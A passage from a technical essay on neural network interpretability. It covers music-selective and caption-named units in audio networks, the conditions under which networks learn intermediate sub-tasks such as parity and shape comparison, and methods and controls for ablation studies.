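Loudness explains little of the preference. The ratio was still 1.97 when Kim's group set all clips to the same average amplitude, and 1.70 when they reduced the music to one sixty-fourth of the power of the other sounds.

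The second control tests whether the units respond to how music unfolds over time. The researchers cut recordings into segments of equal length and rearranged them so that neighbouring segments joined smoothly. This preserves the original structure only within each segment, so short segments destroy most of it. The units' average response was 0.768 for the original music, 0.775 for music rearranged in 800-millisecond segments, and 0.599 for 50-millisecond segments. The other units in the layer responded about equally to every version.

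Kim and colleagues conclude that the units encode the temporal structure of music on several timescales, but these timescales are short. The response fell significantly only when the music was cut into segments of 200 milliseconds or less and rearranged. At 120 beats a minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds, so rearranging 400-millisecond segments scrambles the order of the beats and most of the melody, yet the units responded about as strongly as they did to the original music. They also responded less to other sounds cut into short segments, though segment length had a weaker effect. The units seem to follow patterns within a note or two, which other sounds also contain to some degree.

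To find out how training produced the preference, the researchers changed the training data. They first shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise which clip had which label. The most music-selective units in that network responded about equally to long and short segments. Exposure to the clips was therefore not enough to produce sensitivity to timing, which depended on learning something that held for new sounds. They then removed speech as well as music from the training data. The ratio for music fell only to 1.77, but the units became less sensitive to segment length. The units most selective for speech in this network responded only 1.31 times more strongly to speech than to other sounds, so a network does not form a detector for every category missing from its training data.

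Finally, they tested whether the networks relied on the music-selective units to detect sounds unrelated to music. When they set those units to zero, performance on the non-music categories fell in all five networks (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can give with five). It fell further than when they silenced units with middling or low selectivity, or the units with the strongest average response to all sounds. A second version of the test, apparently run over individual sound categories, gives an effect size of 0.917 for the fall from the intact network and 0.719 for the comparison with the strongest-responding units, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The paper shows the size of the fall only in a chart. It also gives the number of silenced units as 16, although 12.5% of 256 is 32.

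These units therefore track music to some extent, and the network's answers depend on them. Yet detecting music was not an intermediate sub-task. None of the training clips contained music, so detecting it could not have helped the network predict the label. The units must have developed because they respond to something useful in other sounds, perhaps steady pitch or regular repetition. Music has a lot of this, so the units respond more strongly to music as a by-product.

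The kick-drum unit could have developed in a similar way. A unit that a genre classifier has learned to use for low, sudden sounds will also respond to kick drums, so it will look like a drum detector when tested on excerpts that contain them. Testing it on recordings of slammed doors and distant thunder would help show whether it responds to drums specifically or to low, sudden sounds in general.

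### Naming units from captions

Kim and colleagues chose their category in advance. Audio Network Dissection, which Wu, Lin and Weng introduced in *AND* (2024), searches for a description instead. It relies on an audio model to describe each clip in words and a language model to find what the descriptions have in common:

1. SALMONN, a model that can caption sounds, describes every clip in a collection.
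2. For each unit, the method finds the five clips that activate it most and the five that activate it least.
3. Llama 2, a language model, summarises what each group of five captions has in common.
4. The method deletes any point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second. If both groups are free of background noise, that can't be what the unit responds to.
5. It extracts key words from the remaining text, such as adjectives that describe sound.

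A separate branch picks a name for each unit from a fixed list. It compares each word with all the captions and chooses the word whose scores best match the unit's activity, much as CLIP-Dissect does for images.

Wu and her co-authors applied the method to three networks that classify ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 clips in 50 categories such as water drops, dogs and church bells. One network, AST, learned from labels throughout, first on AudioSet and then on ESC-50. The other two used BEATs, which first learns from unlabeled sound. The researchers then trained all of BEATs on ESC-50 in one version and only its final layer in the other. A unit that detects one of these categories may simply reflect the training labels.

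As a check, they named the output units, whose correct names are known. The fixed-list branch got 100% right for AST, 76% for the fully trained BEATs and 58% for the other version. These figures come from the best of five rules for matching words to activity. With the worst rule, it got only 2% right for AST, the chance rate for 50 names. Hidden units have no known correct names to use in choosing between the rules.

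The researchers used human judgement to evaluate the descriptions of hidden units. A trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave poor results, so they rated the descriptions of 120 units themselves. The summaries, using the top five clips, averaged a reasonable 3.49 out of 5 for accuracy, though the researchers were rating a method they had designed.

They also tested whether the names predict what a unit does. For each of the 50 categories, they set every unit whose key words included it to zero and recorded how much the network's score changed, for clips of that category and for all the others:

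| Network | Units removed | Change for the named category | Change for other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 2,808 named | −10.73 | −6.83 |
| AST | 3,000 random | −13.52 | −13.48 |
| BEATs, fully trained on ESC-50 | 2,677 named | −2.00 | −0.51 |
| BEATs, final layer only | 2,906 named | −0.65 | −0.55 |

In AST, removing the named units affected the named category more than the others, so the names carry some information. But removing a similar number of random units lowered the named category's score even further. The result in the fully trained BEATs is more convincing, because random removal lowered both scores by only 0.55. The fixed list had named AST's output units perfectly, but removing hidden units chosen with it produced almost no difference between the named category and the rest, so success on output units poorly predicted success on hidden ones.

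The paper's broadest claim is that these networks recognise sounds through combinations of basic acoustic features more than through high-level concepts. To test this in AST, Wu and colleagues divided the adjectives in the units' descriptions into basic ones ("high-pitched", "high-quality", "clear" and "loud") and high-level ones (all others, such as "dramatic" and "repetitive"). Removing the units with the largest number of basic adjectives lowered accuracy more than removing those with the largest number of high-level ones. The difference was over ten percentage points when a tenth of the units were removed. Removing units for any single basic adjective had much less effect, which is why Wu and colleagues emphasise combinations.

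A method based on captions could favour this conclusion. The test compares only adjectives, but the obvious high-level concept in a recording of a dog is "dog", a noun. Llama 2 had also discarded adjectives that could not describe the tone, emotion or acoustic features of a sound. The remaining "high-level" adjectives were words like "dramatic", which few people would expect a network to use to tell dogs from church bells. When the researchers removed the units with the most nouns, accuracy fell more than with random removal at some settings and less at others.

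The captions also use words such as "high-quality" and "clear", which usually describe the recording rather than the sound. For one unit, the top five clips were three of breaking glass, one of water drops and one of a mouse click. The summary listed "loud and intense" first, "high-pitched" second and breaking or tapping sounds third. Another summary listed a possible use in video games or films as one of the features its clips shared.

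Some of the words match the sound. Wu's group measured the clips and found that units described as "loud" had louder top clips than other units. Removing units described with basic adjectives had a larger effect than removing units described with the other kind, though only slightly larger than removing random units. This doesn't show that the network relies more on acoustic features than on objects, because the test didn't compare the two.

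### Networks without a final label

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, offer evidence on the same question without using captions. They studied M2D, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of spectrograms and has no labels. To find units specific to a class, they calculated the share of each class's clips that gave the unit a positive activity, scaled these shares to add up to 1, and took the entropy:

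$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

In a collection with 11 instrument families, a unit's entropy ranges from 0, if it is active for only one family, to 2.40, if it is active equally often for all of them. The researchers kept the units with the lowest entropy and then, for each class, selected those most often active for it.

They did this separately for two collections of everyday sounds and checked whether the same units came up. For "train", the units from one collection overlapped more with those for "wind" in the other than with those for "train", probably because wind is audible in many recordings of trains. Similarly, the units for "cough" overlapped more with those for "dog" than with those for "cough". This supports the view that units follow how things sound more than what they are. However, M2D had no labels to teach it that two different-sounding trains belong together, so the result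 doesn't show whether the same is true of networks that had such labels.

Kawamura and colleagues also tested networks on NSynth, a collection of single notes labelled by instrument family or octave. M2D had an average of 98.5 specific units per class, while a network of the same design trained on AudioSet's labels had 49.7. These counts are hard to interpret because the method starts by keeping a fixed percentage of each network's units, so it would find some specific units even in a network with random weights. The paper does not test such a network. AudioSet's labels also include many instruments, so instrument units in the second network would reflect its training labels.

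The paper does test whether a classifier uses such units. In M2D, classical music and jazz shared 26 units, and a linear classifier trained on M2D's activity identified both genres perfectly. Setting those 26 units to zero improved the classifier's accuracy on country and pop, while removing 26 random units changed nothing. The classifier's answers evidently depended on the shared units, but the reported effect was on genres other than the two the units were named after.

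Most other recent work on instruments concerns networks that generate music. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of MusicGen, which learns to continue a piece of music one short slice at a time. They kept features active in 1% to 25% of tracks and used Google's Gemini model to name each one from the ten clips that activated it most strongly. The results included features for instruments, timbres and genres. Adding some of these features' directions to the activity while MusicGen was generating music could change what it produced.

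Unlike the lampshade unit in the picture generator, these features responded to existing recordings. But MusicGen's training target is the sound itself, so it has to produce more guitar to continue a guitar part. A genre label such as "rock" doesn't specify the instrument, so an instrument feature in MusicGen is weak evidence that a genre classifier would learn one.

The same caution applies to *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which looks for acoustic concepts in networks that compress and reconstruct sound. *AR&D* (2026) extends the approach to language models that accept sound. It names features by summarising captions of the most representative clips, so it may share the biases of Audio Network Dissection. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) argues that such studies miss the relations between features by looking at them one at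 a time. It aligns several sparse autoencoders to look for musical concepts spread over groups of features.

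## When an intermediate sub-task is learned and when it is not

The results for speech autoencoders suggest that a network is unlikely to learn a sub-task that doesn't help it predict its target. But networks sometimes also fail to learn a sub-task that would make the answer easy to compute, because gradient descent can build a detector only if a partial version of it already reduces the error.

### The learning signal

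Suppose a network has one output, which should be 1 for bedrooms and 0 for forests, and which starts at 0.5 for every photograph. A hidden unit with activity $h$ feeds this output through a weight $w$, which starts at zero. With the squared error that Rumelhart and his co-authors used, the slope for this weight is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \sum (y - d)\,h$$

where $y$ is the output, $d$ is the target, and the sum runs over the training examples. Let the unit be a poor bed detector, with activity 1 for 30 of 100 bedrooms and 5 of 100 forests, and activity 0 for the rest. The slope is 30 × (−0.5) + 5 × 0.5 = −12.5, so gradient descent increases the weight. Once the weight is positive, the error signal also reaches the unit through it, and the detector improves.

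The process starts because the unit's activity correlates with the label. This fits a result from the 2014 scene classifier, where the number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative.

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One way to find the parity of three bits is to find the parity of A and B first and then combine it with C:

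| A | B | C | Parity of A and B | Parity of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The parity of A and B is 1 in four rows, and the answer is 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two. A unit that computes this sub-task perfectly therefore has a slope of 2 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.5 = 0, so its weight to the output does not change. The unit helps only if a later unit combines its output with C.

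For a network to learn a sub-task, the sub-task must have some correlation with the final label, at least once the network combines it with other information. Hsu and colleagues attribute the phoneme and word detectors in speech networks mainly to the architecture and the compositional target, but parity is just as compositional, so a compositional target is not enough.

A network can still learn the parity of three bits by another route. If $s$ is the number of ones, then

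$$\text{parity} = s - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2)$$

For $s$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0, 1, 0 and 1. Three ordinary hidden units can compute the three terms directly from the bits. The unit for the last term is active only when all three bits are 1, so it correlates with the answer from the start. None of the three units follows the parity of A and B, so a search for a detector of that parity would find nothing, even though the network is always right.

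### Why the signal fades

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah tested longer strings in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They chose a random subset of the $d$ bit positions and trained a network to compute the parity of the bits in those positions. The network had one hidden layer with $10d$ units, which is enough to represent this function. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as $d$ grew, and at about 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

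They also proved why a larger network would not solve the problem. There are $2^d$ possible subsets, and each gives its own gradient. At any fixed setting of the weights, these gradients differ from their average by a mean squared distance of at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

where $G$ limits how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For 30 bits, $2^d$ is about a billion. The gradient is then almost the same whichever subset is correct, so following it can't reveal the subset. The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits matter. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

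Their second experiment had an intermediate sub-task that a network can easily learn by itself. Each image showed a line sloping up or down. The network received $k$ images and had to determine whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One part of the network gave each image a score, and another part combined the scores. The researchers trained some networks end to end, using only the final answer, and others with the slope of each line as an extra target.

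With the extra target, the networks quickly learned the task for every $k$ tested. End-to-end training worked for one or two images and failed completely for three, even though it ran for 20,000 steps instead of 2,500.

A small calculation shows how the benefit of a partial solution shrinks. Suppose the first part classifies each slope correctly with the same probability, its mistakes are independent, and the second part combines the results perfectly. The network's final answers are then correct this often:

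| Slopes classified correctly | One image | Two images | Three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 75.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 86.45% |

With three images, improving the slope detector from 50% to 55% accuracy raises the final accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, a gain that would take roughly a million examples to distinguish from chance. Improving the detector from 90% to 95% raises the final accuracy by almost 11 points. The sub-task is therefore hard to start learning from the final label, but easy to refine once the network has mostly learned it.

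The gradients in the actual experiment behaved similarly. At the start of training, Shalev-Shwartz's group compared the part of the gradient that carried information about the target with the gradient's random variation across examples. For three or more images, the informative part was so small relative to the variation that the variation and rounding errors could hide it.

The two-image networks show that a sub-task can be learned even if it has no correlation with the label by itself. Knowing one slope does not help predict the parity of two, but the network's initial random weights combine the two scores to some extent, which produced a strong enough signal for training to learn the sub-task.

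*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports a similar breakdown in a handwritten-digit recognition network with extra trainable modules stacked on top. With one extra module, end-to-end training reached nearly 99% accuracy. With three, only one run in ten succeeded. With four, every run failed and the weights stayed close to their initial values.

### Comparing shapes

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) gives the best-known example of a network failing to find a useful sub-task. Each image had 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contained three Tetris-like shapes. The image generator chose from ten shapes, rotated them by multiples of 90 degrees, drew each at one of two sizes, and put each in its own block of an 8 by 8 grid. The final label said whether all three shapes were the same, ignoring rotation and size.

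Identifying the shapes is an obvious sub-task, but it helps only when the network compares blocks. If each shape is equally common in "same" and "different" images, knowing the shape in one block doesn't change the odds of either answer.

Gülçehre and Bengio built a structured network for the task. Its first part applied the same small network to each of the 64 blocks and produced 11 numbers per block, enough for ten shapes and "empty". Its second part combined these numbers into an answer. In the version with hints, they first trained the block network to name the shape in each block, and then trained the second part on the final label. In the version without hints, both parts learned from the final label alone. The table gives the percentage of errors on new images, where guessing would give 50%:

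| Network | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Structured, without hints | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

Without hints, the structured network clearly learned something from 80,000 images, and a larger version with carefully tuned settings cut its error to 6.7%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks can learn this task only with hints, though people sometimes cite it that way. Most of the other methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, stayed near chance.

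The version without hints made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes. With 20,000 images, it fit the training labels in a way that was almost useless on new images, so a network's success on its training data is no evidence that it has learned the sub-task.

Hints mattered most at the beginning of training. In another test, Gülçehre and Bengio trained the network with hints for a single pass through 40,000 images, after which it still got 39% of new images wrong. They then continued training without hints, and the error was zero by the 18th pass. This fits the calculation for the sloping lines, where a partly trained detector receives a much stronger signal than an untrained one.

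The two groups explain these failures differently. Gülçehre and Bengio suggest that training gets stuck in an "effective local minimum", a setting of the weights from which gradient descent can't reach a much better one in reasonable time. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors argue that the gradients contain too little information and too much noise. They describe the shape experiment as conceptually similar to theirs.

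Later results point to a weak training signal rather than an impassable barrier, at least for this task. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) solved it with 100% accuracy using a generic network and no hints. Their network had 98.5% fewer weights than the tuned one from 2016, but it used newer training techniques, including batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. It was trained on 486,000 images; with 80,000, its error rate was 1%. They also rebuilt the 2016 network and found that it made progress when trained for more than 1,000 passes.

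Ramapuram and Webb then made the task harder. In one version, an image contained eight symbols of up to four types, and the network had to say whether all the symbols could be sorted into matching pairs. Ten runs of ResNet-34, a standard image network, averaged 79% accuracy after training on 100 million images. A network designed to add up evidence for each symbol type across the image reached 100%, but it too fell short of 100% on the version with 14 symbols of seven types. Whether a network learns such a task depends on its architecture and training method as well as on the labels.

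### Adding the intermediate answers

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate answers can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. One of their examples is the parity of an unknown half of $d$ bits. Their recurrent network reads the bits and then outputs the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer. It receives the correct result of each earlier step during training but uses its own results during testing.

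For 32 bits, 16 of which matter, there are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps. Learning from the final answer alone means finding the right 16 bits among about 601 million possible subsets. The first intermediate answer depends on only two bits, and there are 496 possible pairs. Later steps are similar, since each combines two earlier results.

Mistakes could build up over the steps, but Wies and his co-authors show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps, each measured when the earlier results are correct. If each of the 15 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. They also prove that the number of training steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$.

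Wies and colleagues extend the result to any function computable in polynomial time, if training includes enough of the intermediate answers. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. They also cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers in which accuracy rose from about 35% to over 99% when training included the intermediate calculations.

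These networks aren't examples of emergence, because they were trained on the sub-tasks. If a network has a detector for a sub-task that has almost no correlation with the final label, it may have been trained on that sub-task too.

### The random hierarchy model

The final label gives a network almost no signal for learning the sub-tasks of parity, but a strong one for learning to detect beds when the label is "bedroom". In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built the random hierarchy model, an artificial task between these extremes for which they could calculate how many examples a network needs.

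Each input belongs to one of $n_c$ classes. To make an input, a program replaces the class with a pair of high-level features, chosen at random from the $m$ pairs that belong to that class. It then replaces each feature with one of $m$ pairs of lower-level features, and continues in the same way for $L$ levels. The $m$ pairs that can stand for the same feature are interchangeable, and Cagnetta's group call them synonyms. The rules that assign pairs to features are random, but no pair belongs to two features at the same level. Someone who knew the rules could work backwards from the input to the class, and the intermediate sub-task at each step would be to identify the feature that each pair stands for. The network receives only the input and the class.

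The number of training examples that deep networks need is approximately

$$P^* = n_c\, m^L$$

For 8 classes, 8 variants and 3 levels, this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Each input has eight low-level features and is produced by seven choices between variants, so there are 8 × 8⁷, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network needs about 0.02% of them. "Learned" here means the error on new inputs is less than a tenth of the error from guessing, or less than 8.75% in this case. The formula is most accurate when $m$ is large, and it agreed well with experiments on convolutional networks.

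The formula follows from counting. Because the rules are random, a low-level pair occurs more often in some classes than in others. Its variants have the same class frequencies, since swapping one variant for another never changes the class. With enough examples, these frequencies show which pairs are variants of each other.

With $v$ features at each level, the real differences in frequency between classes have a relative size of about

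$$\text{signal} = \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}$$

A training set of $P$ examples contains an average of $P/(n_c m v)$ for each combination of a class and a pair in a given position, so the random error in the measured frequencies is about

$$\text{noise} = \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}$$

Setting the signal equal to the noise gives $P = n_c m^L$, and $v$ cancels out. If $v$ is also 8, the signal is $(512/64)^{-1/2}$, or 0.35. With 512 examples, the noise is 1, which hides the signal. The noise falls to 0.35 with 4,096 examples and to 0.11 with 40,960.

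Gradient descent uses these frequencies too. In a simplified network, Cagnetta and his co-authors show that the first training step changes a unit's response to a pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurs in each class. Variants have the same true frequencies, so with enough examples the unit's response to each changes by nearly the same amount. With too few examples, noise makes these changes differ. Once a layer responds to variants alike, later layers have a simpler problem, with four features instead of eight. This is why the network learns to ignore the choice of variant at about the same sample size at which it learns the task.

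To test this in deep networks, the researchers swapped variants in the input and measured

$$S = \frac{\text{average squared change in a layer's activity after swapping variants}}{\text{average squared difference in activity between unrelated inputs}}$$

When $S$ is near 1, swapping one variant for another changes the layer's output as much as substituting an unrelated input. When it is near 0, the swap has almost no effect. In the network with 8 classes, 8 variants and 3 levels, $S$ fell at about the same training-set size as the error on new inputs. Swaps of the lowest-level variants came to have little effect from the second layer onward, and for each higher level this began one layer later. Sensitivity to swaps fell at all levels together as the training set grew.

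The researchers then changed the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class. This removed the correlations with the class but kept the levels and variants. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even when they trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is a special case of this version, with two classes, two features and two variants.

For real data, the formula is only a rough guide. Cagnetta's group estimate that learning CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. This range depends on guesses of three levels and 5 to 15 variants, and photographs have no clear rules for what counts as a variant.

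### What to expect when looking for a detector

These results suggest checking how well a concept predicts the final label before looking for its detector. For example, drums would be a poor candidate in a genre classifier if every genre uses them. The check should also cover combinations of concepts, since knowing one slope alone did not help predict the parity of two.

Whether a network learns a sub-task also depends on the amount of training data. In the random hierarchy model, a network with too few examples can fit its training data without learning to treat variants alike. A researcher who finds no detector in such a network could search networks trained on more data. Detectors should appear at about the amount of data where accuracy on new inputs improves.

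Swapping variants is also a useful test of a possible detector. A unit for "lamp" should respond about equally to a desk lamp and a chandelier. Each of the six lamp units in Zhou's scene classifier responded to a particular type of lamp, so none of them had merged the variants, though a later unit could have done so by adding their outputs.

A layer that responds the same way to all variants of a feature may still have no single unit that detects only that feature. In the simplified network, each hidden unit has fixed random weights to the classes, and its response to a pair is a weighted sum of that pair's class frequencies. Each unit responds equally to all variants of one feature, but it also responds to other features at different strengths, so the information about each feature is spread over many units.

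A missing detector can also mean that the network solves the task another way. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, give an example with four hidden units. The network receives two objects, each as a list of numbers, and has to say whether they are the same. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the two lists, the four units together compute

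$$|s_1 + s_2| - \rho\,|s_1 - s_2|$$

and a positive result means "same". When the objects are identical, the second term is zero and the answer is correct. When they differ, a large $\rho$ usually makes the result negative. With $\rho$ = 10 and random objects, this happens about 94% of the time. The network never identifies either object, so it has no detector for any particular one.

Training can produce weights with this structure. Tong and Pehlevan found them in networks in what they call the rich regime, where hidden activity changes substantially during training. These networks learned from few objects and gave correct answers for new ones. Networks in the lazy regime, where hidden activity hardly changes, needed many more training objects, especially when the lists were long. Lazy training also failed on the random hierarchy model, even when the network's structure matched the task.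 Someone looking for learned detectors should therefore check whether training changed the layer substantially.

Speech offers a less artificial example, since a model without phoneme units reached the lower part of the human range on a word-recognition test.

If a network does well on new inputs but has no unit for the sub-task, it may encode the sub-task across several units or solve the main task in a different way. A linear probe with suitable controls can help distinguish these explanations. Success suggests that the network encodes the sub-task across several units, while failure makes a different solution more likely. However, a probe can also fail because the layer encodes the sub-task in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

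## Testing whether the network uses a detector

A scene classifier may contain a unit that tracks lamps and still not use it to name the scene. Researchers usually test whether a network uses a unit by ablation. They remove the unit from the trained network, or replace its activity, and check whether the network's answers change. They do not retrain the network afterwards, because it could learn to do without the unit.

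### Four choices in an ablation

The researcher has to choose which units to remove, what to replace their activity with, which output to measure, and which other units to remove for comparison.

When researchers test many units, luck can inflate the damage measured for the most damaging ones, as it can in the search for matching concepts. They therefore choose units on one set of inputs and measure the damage on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this for the 144 attention heads of a transformer (the parts of its layers that move information between positions). Removing the five heads that mattered most on the first set did more damage on the second set than removing matched heads drawn at random. The paper also describes a programming mistake that is easy to make, in which the code removes part of a layer's output after the layer has mixed all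 its heads together. The correct and incorrect versions of the code had no heads in common among their top five.

The replacement activity matters too. Suppose a lamp unit has activity 4 for photographs with lamps and 0 for all others, and a fifth of the photographs contain lamps:

| Replacement | New activity, photograph with a lamp | New activity, photograph without a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
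| Mean over the data set | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value from another photograph, chosen at random | 4 (20% of the time) or 0 | 4 (20% of the time) or 0 |
| Value from a copy of the photograph with the lamp removed or added | 0 | 4 |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) says there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a part of a network, and mentions optimal ablation, which sets the part to the constant that minimises the network's error. For this lamp unit, though, zero is an ordinary value, and the mean of 0.8 never occurs. A similar pattern may explain why Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero.

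Zero ablation gives this unit the activity that normally goes with no lamp. On a photograph with a lamp, this inverts the unit's signal rather than deleting it, and on a photograph without one it changes nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this point by placing all replacements on one scale, where +1 leaves a signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. On a photograph with a lamp, replacing this unit's activity with zero scores −1, and replacing it with the mean scores −0.6. Only an activity of 2, halfway between the unit's two usual values, would remove the signal.

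Some results hold when a different value replaces the units' activations, but a result that holds for only one kind of replacement may be a product of that replacement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed small groups of units that seemed to serve particular kinds of task. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points on the group's own tasks and by at most 1.3 points on others, whether the replacement was zero or the mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found an apparent specialisation that was significant in every model when the replacement came from other inputs, but in none when it was the mean. When the replacement was zero, the specialisation disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

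Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it can miss small effects. The network's score for an answer is more sensitive. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of networks that take both pictures and text, removing one attention head often left the answer the same but reduced the gap between its score and the alternative's.

Comparison units are necessary because removing almost any unit may do some damage. In the test of Audio Network Dissection on AST, for example, removing random units did more harm than removing the named ones. The comparison should use many random draws, each with the same number of units as the tested set and from the same layer.

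Even then, removing the chosen units may do more damage only because it changes the layer's activity more. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduces a control for this. If replacing the outputs of a network block with their means changes four of them by 3, −1, 0 and 2, the control applies the same changes in a shuffled order, such as 0, 3, 2 and −1. The disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

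In the smallest of three MambaVision image networks, the real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so this control can reveal a difference. The two networks differ partly because removing a single MambaVision block did little damage. These experiments removed whole blocks. A similar control for a single unit would change other units in the same layer by the same amount.

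### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new inputs rose. They then tested whether the error rose more when they removed class-selective units, which respond mainly to one of the network's output classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

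Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 with an ablation study that measured accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

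Both findings can hold because overall accuracy is an average over the classes. If removing a unit costs one class 30 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, the average falls by

$$\frac{30}{365} \approx 0.08 \text{ points}$$

Removing a unit that has a small effect on every class can easily lower average accuracy more. If accuracy on each class falls by 0.5 points, overall accuracy also falls by 0.5 points, six times as much, although the drop in any single class is too small to notice. In the network Zhou's group studied, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy slightly less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class much more.

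The accuracy loss for the worst-affected class can be large partly by chance, because it is the largest of 365 losses, each measured on 200 photographs. If removing a unit flipped 4% of answers at random, as many from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the loss for a class would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04/200}$, or 1.4 points, and the largest of 365 such losses would typically be about 4 points. A loss of 23 points is far beyond that, and for more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer. Chance affects those losses in the same way, but the worst-affected classes lost less accuracy.

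They then removed units one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. They apparently chose the units and measured the drops in accuracy on the same photographs, so these figures are probably somewhat too high, but the difference between chosen and random units is too large to be due to chance.

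Zhou's group and Morcos's used the same selectivity index but asked different questions. Their dispute therefore doesn't come from the use of different selectivity measures, which Gale and colleagues blame for part of the wider disagreement. For a lamp unit, the useful question is whether the network needs it for scenes where lamps are informative, so accuracy on those scenes is the right measure. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some single units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

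### Removing groups of object units

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues applied the per-class test to groups of units in a VGG-16 scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a scene, using training photographs, and then measured the effect of removing groups on new photographs. For ski resorts, the four most important were the snow, mountain, house and tree units already mentioned, and the table adds the results for larger groups:

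| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units leaves the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts, so it needs at least some of them. Keeping only those 20 preserves most of its ability, so the layer's other 492 units contribute little to this decision. On average across the 365 scenes, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

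The 20 units also help the network recognise scenes other than ski resorts. Average accuracy over the 365 scenes fell by 0.7 points. Going from recognising every ski resort to recognising none would account for only 0.27 points of that, so accuracy on other scenes must have fallen too. One would expect this of units for snow or trees, which help identify many scenes.

Bau's group picked these units for their effect and looked up their names afterwards, so the ski resort result doesn't show that units with recognisable names matter more. In a separate test, units among the four most important for many scenes matched labelled concepts better than units that were important for one scene or none, possibly because a unit that detects a real sub-task can help with many final labels.

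### Networks trained to be less selective

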